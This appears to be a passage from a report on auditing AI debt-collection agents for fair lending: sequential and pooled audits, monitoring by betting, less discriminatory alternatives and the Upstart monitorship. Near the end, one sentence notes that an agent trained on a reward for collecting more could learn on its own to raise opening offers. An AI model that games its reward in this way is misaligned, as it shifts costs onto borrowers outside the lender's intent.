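Conversations cost money, and an outside auditor may be allowed to hold only a limited number, so one way to save is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes how to do this for a hypothetical regulator that tolerates a gap in loan approvals up to some limit. After each decision, the auditor calculates how well the results so far fit a gap above the limit and how well they fit a gap below it. The model fails if a gap above the limit fits at least 16 times better, and passes if a gap below it fits about 5 times better. Otherwise the auditor continues until the budget runs out and then reports that the audit was inconclusive.

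Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the audit on models that predict people's incomes, with a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 decisions. Where the true gap was about 17 points, the audit needed around 200 decisions and was right every time. Where it was about 9 points, the audit needed around 2,400 and was inconclusive in 25% to 30% of runs. An audit that always used all 4,000 was right at least 95% of the time. The audit therefore needs far fewer decisions only when the model is clearly over or under the limit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that their thresholds guarantee an exact error rate.

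A debt audit also needs more conversations when there is a tolerance. If a regulator allowed a gap of 2 points, the auditor in the running example would have to show that the 4-point gap is larger than 2 points, not just larger than zero. That takes about 392 conversations per group instead of 98.

Auditors can also reduce the number of queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small stand-in models to reproduce the audited model's answers so far. Many stand-ins would fit those answers, so the researchers look for the two that imply the largest and smallest gaps between groups. The true gap should lie between them. The researchers then query the audited model on the cases where these two stand-ins disagree most, retrain, and repeat until the range is narrow.

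One study measured how much better a model ranks cases for one group than for another, and counted the queries needed to get within 0.02 of the true difference. For a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, their method took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for sampling evenly from each group. For GPT-4.1 mini guessing people's occupations from short biographies, it took 340 instead of 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the GPT-4.1 mini test took 148 queries instead of 212, and the method was less accurate than simple sampling for about the first 100 queries.

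It is unclear how much of this saving would carry over to negotiation. The method picks from a pool of about 50,000 existing texts, gets one score for each, and requires the stand-ins to match every score closely. If two identical calls settle 9 points apart, there is no single score to match. An auditor could average several calls for each profile, but the extra calls would use up part of the saving.

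### Pooling audits

Several auditors can also share their results. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) simulated two auditors of the same system checking different traits, such as sex and marital status. Sharing their queries and answers cut their average error by 17.4% to 24.6%, because an answer collected to test one trait also provides information about the other. When up to five auditors agreed in advance to send equal numbers of queries for every combination of traits, the benefit eventually shrank or reversed, because small combinations took queries away from large ones.

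Auditors of a debt agent may not be able to share transcripts containing borrowers' finances. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) have auditors share only four counts: how many people they tested in each of two groups, and how many in each group got the positive decision. Adding up these counts gives exactly the gap that one auditor with all the data would find, while averaging the auditors' separate gaps does not, because each auditor may have tested an unusual set of people. In a simulation with 20 auditors, where the gap could range from −1 to 1, the spread between the separate estimates grew from 0.14 to 1.81 as the auditors' cases became less alike, and many estimates had the gap in the wrong direction.

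Because settlements are percentages, not yes-or-no decisions, each auditor would have to report the number of borrowers, the sum of their settlement percentages, and the sum of the squares of those percentages, which is needed to calculate the margin of error. The auditors would also have to report these figures separately for recent and older debts. If they pooled only each group's totals in the running example, they would get the overall gap of 6 points instead of the 4-point gap between equally late borrowers.

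When auditors pool their counts, one allied with the audited company can invent counts that cancel out a real gap. Biswas and colleagues tested 20 honest auditors with 1 to 19 dishonest ones on a model that predicts occupations. With no defense, the pooled result wrongly cleared the model in 97% of audits. Their defense has auditors report in rounds and gives less weight to those whose new counts do not fit their earlier ones, since a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its counts to offset the honest reports. This reduced wrong verdicts to 3% of audits and the average error by 78%. The defense assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the company cannot tell audit queries from ordinary ones.

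### When a result expires

An audit describes the agent the auditor tested. Hartmann and colleagues stress that their bounds hold only for one measure, one set of inputs and one moment. A new model, a rewritten instruction, a wider settlement range or another round of training can change how the agent responds to an accent or a hesitant answer. The result can also go out of date without any change to the agent, for example if layoffs bring in borrowers with different stories.

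Sometimes the lender will not know that the agent has changed. Part of the data in *AgentFairBench* came from a service that let users select a general model tier but did not report which exact version answered. A lender whose vendor works this way could not tell whether an earlier audit still applies to the current agent.

An agent may change before an auditor can collect enough real calls to test it. In the earlier example, the lender revises its agent every week, and each version talks to about 20 borrowers from each group. Collecting 98 per group would take five weeks, and by then the agent would have changed several times. Checking whether an update widened the gap takes even more conversations, because the auditor has to estimate the gap before and after the update, each with its own error. Detecting a 4-point change takes about 196 independent conversations per group for each version.

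Matched tests with fictitious accounts are better suited to checking an update because the lender can run them before releasing it. If the lender uses the same profiles for each version, the profiles' circumstances don't affect the comparison between versions. It should still replace some profiles regularly, in case they end up in the agent's training data.

### Watching the agent continuously

Tests before release cannot cover everything real borrowers say, so a lender may also want to monitor live calls. Repeating the usual significance test every month raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year of separate monthly tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing all calls to date each month also raises the risk, though more slowly.

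If the lender knows in advance that it will test 12 times, it can divide the 5% by 12 and use a significance level of about 0.4% each month. This requires about 172 conversations per group each month instead of 98. If it has no fixed end date, it could halve the level after every test, but by the twelfth it would need very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check after every call without raising the risk of a false alarm. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each new pair of borrowers, one from each group. If the agent treats the groups alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and reports a gap only when the stake reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false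 alarm, however many times they look.

Suppose the auditor of the running example bets that group B will pay more, and pairs borrowers who are equally late. The settlement range of 40% to 80% becomes a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4-point difference is 0.1. If the auditor bets at a rate of one half, the stake after each pair is:

new stake = old stake × (1 + 0.5 × difference between B and A)

The stake grows by 5% when the group B borrower in a pair pays 4 points more, and shrinks by 5% when that borrower pays 4 points less. If every pair showed the 4-point gap, the stake would pass $20 after 62 pairs. With the example's standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 90 pairs on average, although some audits would take much longer. The auditor does not know the best rate in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it after each pair.

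Researchers compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Without a correction, the ordinary tests sometimes raised false alarms more than half the time. With the halving rule, they were usually slower than betting to detect a real gap. The betting method stayed within its promised error rate. It also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, so a lender does not have to restart the test each time it updates the agent.

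The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test detects a real gap. If one version of the agent treats group B worse for a few weeks and the next version corrects it, the stake may never reach $20, and the test would then raise no alarm even though borrowers who called during those weeks paid more. The test also requires each borrower's group, so if a lender has only BISG estimates, the errors in those estimates would affect every bet.

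## Business justification and less discriminatory ways to bargain

Once an audit has traced a gap to a practice, a disparate impact claim depends on whether the lender can justify the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender that wants to close a gap has to work through both questions even if nobody sues.

### Whether collecting more money is reason enough

Under the Fair Housing Act, a lender must show that its practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lending platform Upstart, explains in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) that a credit model often passes if it predicts a relevant outcome, such as default, for reasons other than its link to a protected trait.

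A lender would probably defend a bargaining agent by saying that it recovers more money. Collecting debts is clearly legitimate, and the borrowers in the running example owe the full $4,000, so the lender can describe any settlement as a concession they weren't entitled to. A court would probably accept this justification for using an agent at all.

Extra revenue is a weaker defense of a particular bargaining rule, because that revenue may be the same gap the lender has to justify. Equally late borrowers in group B pay $160 more than those in group A, which comes to $160,000 for every 1,000 borrowers in group B. If extra revenue were enough, a lender could justify overcharging a group by citing the money the overcharge brought in, and larger overcharges would be easier to justify.

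This is less of a problem in credit scoring, because a lender can justify a higher price when the score predicts a higher loss. When an agent gets 64% from one borrower and 60% from another who is equally late, the difference doesn't cover any extra risk. The lender has a stronger case if it can show that a counteroffer reveals how much a borrower can afford, though in the earlier example this justified only 3 of the 10 points.

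The law is unsettled on which business interests can justify a disparity. Relman Colfax notes that some people want courts to read lenders' legitimate interests narrowly. Many lenders read them broadly. Black and colleagues found institutions that were comfortable justifying a disparity by projected lost profits, or by saying that everyone in the industry did the same. A former regulator they interviewed doubted that lost profit was enough.

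According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), no disparate impact challenge to credit scores had succeeded. Creditors also argue, credibly, that scoring gives minority applicants more credit than the methods it replaced. A lender could make the same kind of argument for its agent if its old files showed that human collectors had left a wider gap between groups than the agent does. Most cases would then depend on whether there was a less discriminatory way to bargain.

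### How much worse an alternative may be

The official comment on Regulation B, which NCLC reproduces, protected a practice only if the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. The CFPB deleted that comment in 2026, but courts applying other laws still have to answer the same question, and they word it in different ways.

Some courts require a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase from *Wards Cove*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision on employment. In 1991 a federal appeals court left open whether a feasible but more expensive option can count as equally effective. The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected the phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the lender's interests. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has warned lenders about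 factors that improve a credit score's predictions "only marginally".

None of these formulas contains a number, so lenders choose their own. Some of the firms that Black and colleagues studied accept a 1% to 2% loss of model performance. Others accept none, and one participant described modelers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to narrow a gap between groups.

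### Many models with similar accuracy

Two credit models can each misjudge 10% of applicants but misjudge different people, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. If one turns down fewer members of a protected group, a lender could switch to it at little cost. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a rejected applicant who can produce an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups may be able to hold the lender liable.

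Most lenders look for less discriminatory models with drop-one analysis, but a few train thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings and pick the fairest one that performs nearly as well. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model first, because that takes less work than tuning one type exhaustively. The researchers, most of them from the National Fair Housing Alliance, also report that in an earlier project on mortgage models they used *distribution matching*, which pushes a model during training toward giving different groups a similar spread of predictions. It cut racial gaps in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without a loss of accuracy.

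Those results are encouraging, though they come from an advocacy group that is now suing over the CFPB's rule. In the experience of the law firm Relman Colfax, the fairer model usually scores somewhat worse, because engineers tuned the original to do well on that score. Closing a gap for one group can also open one for another, which two of the engineers in the interview study called the "train-crash" problem. Lenders also have repayment outcomes only for borrowers they approved, so no candidate model is trained on the outcomes of people an earlier model wrongly rejected.

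It is disputed whether lenders must search for less discriminatory alternatives. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that they must make reasonable efforts, since better alternatives exist in nearly all cases and plaintiffs are badly placed to find them. The opposing argument is that the plaintiff bears the burden in court. For several years regulators leaned toward recognizing a duty. In 2020, for example, the CFPB gave Upstart, the company that Relman Colfax monitored, a letter offering some regulatory assurance on the condition that it research less discriminatory models. Pressure from examiners drove much of the searching, but that pressure has largely gone.

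Even a documented search may accomplish little if the institution doesn't want to find anything. One engineer said that many institutions want to give "a credible performance" of searching.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors using machine learning and data that include borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that such lenders charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges serving mostly minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores.

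The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', but found no sign that any single input was a proxy for race, sex, national origin or age. It assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate need. It then generated alternative models by trying different combinations of inputs and training settings, and ruled out any that created a significant new gap for another group.

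It was hard to decide which alternatives were accurate enough. Upstart splits its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the errors. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale, so a repeat would come within 10 points of it about 68% of the time. It accepted any alternative inside that range, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty in its own model.

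| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error compared with Upstart's model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's conclusion | Probably viable | Not recommended |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model is exactly right about every borrower, which the monitor knew was untrue. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

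In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This suggests that small differences in performance seen during development can disappear in use. The evidence is imperfect because the monitor had used data through early 2021 to choose which inputs the alternative would drop.

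Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 never went into use. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90, but refused the accuracy standard. Upstart compares two models on identical splits of the data and rejects an alternative that is measurably worse. It argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy, so it cannot accept the loss of accuracy that an ordinary bank might. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart offered its own alternative model, but the monitor did not validate it.

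Upstart's paired comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range measures something else, and it shrinks as testing increases. The monitor estimated that the range would be about 5 points instead of 10 if Upstart used 15 splits, although an error would matter just as much to the business. But a lender that accepts no measurable loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and the monitor warned that its testing could then become "window-dressing". A tolerance stated in money and fixed before anyone sees the candidate models would avoid both problems.

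The monitor, Relman Colfax, has a stake in the wider debate. It now represents the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the CFPB's rule, and one of those plaintiffs is BLDS, which worked on the monitorship.

### Other ways to bargain

A lender with a negotiating agent can search for less discriminatory bargaining rules as well as models. It can screen new rules on simulated borrowers, then randomly assign real accounts to either the old rule or the most promising new one to measure both the cost and the change in the gap. The table applies several rules to the running example, assuming that every account still settles.

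| Rule | Gap between equally late borrowers | Overall gap | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 4 points | 6 points | $4.64 million |
| Group B counters as often as group A | 0 | 2 points | $4.48 million |
| Counteroffers earn 5 points instead of 10, with prices reset to keep the total | 2 points | 4.1 points | $4.64 million |
| One price for each lateness band | 0 | 2.2 points | $4.64 million |
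| Everyone gets the price that people who counter now get | 0 | 2 points | $4.32 million |

The lender could have the agent tell every borrower that it will consider a lower figure. If this led group B to counter as often as group A, group B's average would fall from 61% to 57%, and the lender would collect $160,000 less, or about 3.4%. But if group B still haggled less when invited, inviting everyone would cost the lender $48,000 and widen the gap between equally late borrowers to 4.4 points.

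Narrowing the agent's authority to move on price reduces the gain from haggling, and with it the effect of any difference in haggling between groups. Halving the gain halves the conditional gap. The lender can keep its total the same by raising the price for borrowers who counter and lowering it for those who don't.

**One price for similar accounts.** Charging 62.3% to borrowers less than 180 days late and 51.5% to everyone else also brings in the same total. The remaining 2.2-point gap comes from lateness alone. However, the 1,200 borrowers who now make counteroffers, 400 of them in group B, would each pay $140 to $173 more.

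The lender could offer every borrower the lowest available terms. Letting all borrowers settle recent debts at 58% and older ones at 48% costs $320,000, or 6.9%. If "lowest available" means the 40% floor that the lender authorized, the cost is $1.44 million, and few courts would call that an equally good way to collect.

**Removing names** from the agent's input does not change the results in the table, because the gap there comes from counteroffers. It is still worth doing if a matched test shows that the agent responds to names. Other software can insert the name into the greeting. An agent that works from audio could still respond to an accent.

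Whether a 3.4% loss serves the lender's need "as well" is a close question. Model 2's expected cost was a similar percentage, but of profit. This loss is a percentage of money collected, so its effect on profit would be larger. The monitor's uncertainty argument is also weaker here. With 2,000 accounts and a standard deviation of 10 points, chance variation in the conversations moves the total by only about $18,000 either way, far less than the $160,000 loss. The plaintiff would have a better argument if the lender's collections routinely varied by 5% from quarter to quarter and the lender didn't rewrite the agent in response.

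The single price is the stronger alternative on paper, because a lender that loses nothing has little to object to, but this depends on everyone still settling.

### What the figures leave out

Borrowers who now settle at 58% might refuse 62.3%. If 6% of the 1,200 people facing a higher price refused and paid nothing, the lender would lose about $166,000, more than it would have lost by getting group B to counter as often as group A. Lower terms can also help the lender by leading more borrowers to settle. About a third of the dialogues on DebtBench ended without a deal, and a lender with a similar failure rate could recover the 6.9% cost of the lowest usual terms if those terms brought in about 7% more settlements.

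The lender might also respond by raising its opening offers. Adding 2 points to every price would recover the $160,000 that equal counteroffers cost. Group A would then pay 57% and group B 59%, with no gap between equally late borrowers, but group A would bear the cost instead of the lender. An agent that keeps training on a reward for collecting more could learn to do this without instructions, so a lender that changes the rule for counteroffers should also hold the opening offer constant.

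A single price removes flexibility for people in hardship. Someone who can raise only $1,700 could settle under the current range, which goes as low as $1,600, but not at a single price of $2,493. If such borrowers are more common in group B, a rule that closes the price gap could leave more of that group without a settlement. The lender could add a written exception, such as a fixed lower price for anyone whose income is below a stated amount. That is safer than asking the agent to recognize "extreme hardship", which would bring back the judgment that the single price was meant to remove. The exception would still depend on the agent asking everyone about income.

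### Whether closing a gap is itself discrimination

These rules also raise the CFPB's worry about lenders adjusting their results by race. One commenter on its 2026 rule called this racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has condemned as unconstitutional. Opponents answered that credit, unlike college admission, is not a contest for a limited number of places, so helping one applicant does not disadvantage another. That argument works for the rules whose cost falls on the lender, but it is weaker for a single price that keeps the total constant, because group A then pays an average of $77 more and group B $77 less.

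Even so, a single price applies to everyone, rather than giving a discount only to group B. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. It also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. By analogy, a lender has a stronger legal position if it chooses a new rule for future accounts than if it changes past settlements because of which group received them.

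Lenders have less room to run programs that openly favor a group. ECOA permits *special purpose credit programs*, and Upstart proposed one that would have lowered rates based on applicants' neighborhoods, but the monitor and the advocacy groups did not endorse it. Under the 2026 rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a program, according to NCLC.

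Many firms also fear that using group data in the search itself would be disparate treatment. Some lawyers approved a compromise in which the firm trains many candidate models without the data and uses it only to choose among them. An agent's developers could do the same by training several versions and comparing their group gaps afterward. Adding a penalty for group gaps to the agent's reward would probably work better, but it would use borrowers' group membership during training, which many lenders consider too risky. Black and colleagues think these firms misread the law, but the CFPB's rule is likely to strengthen their fear.
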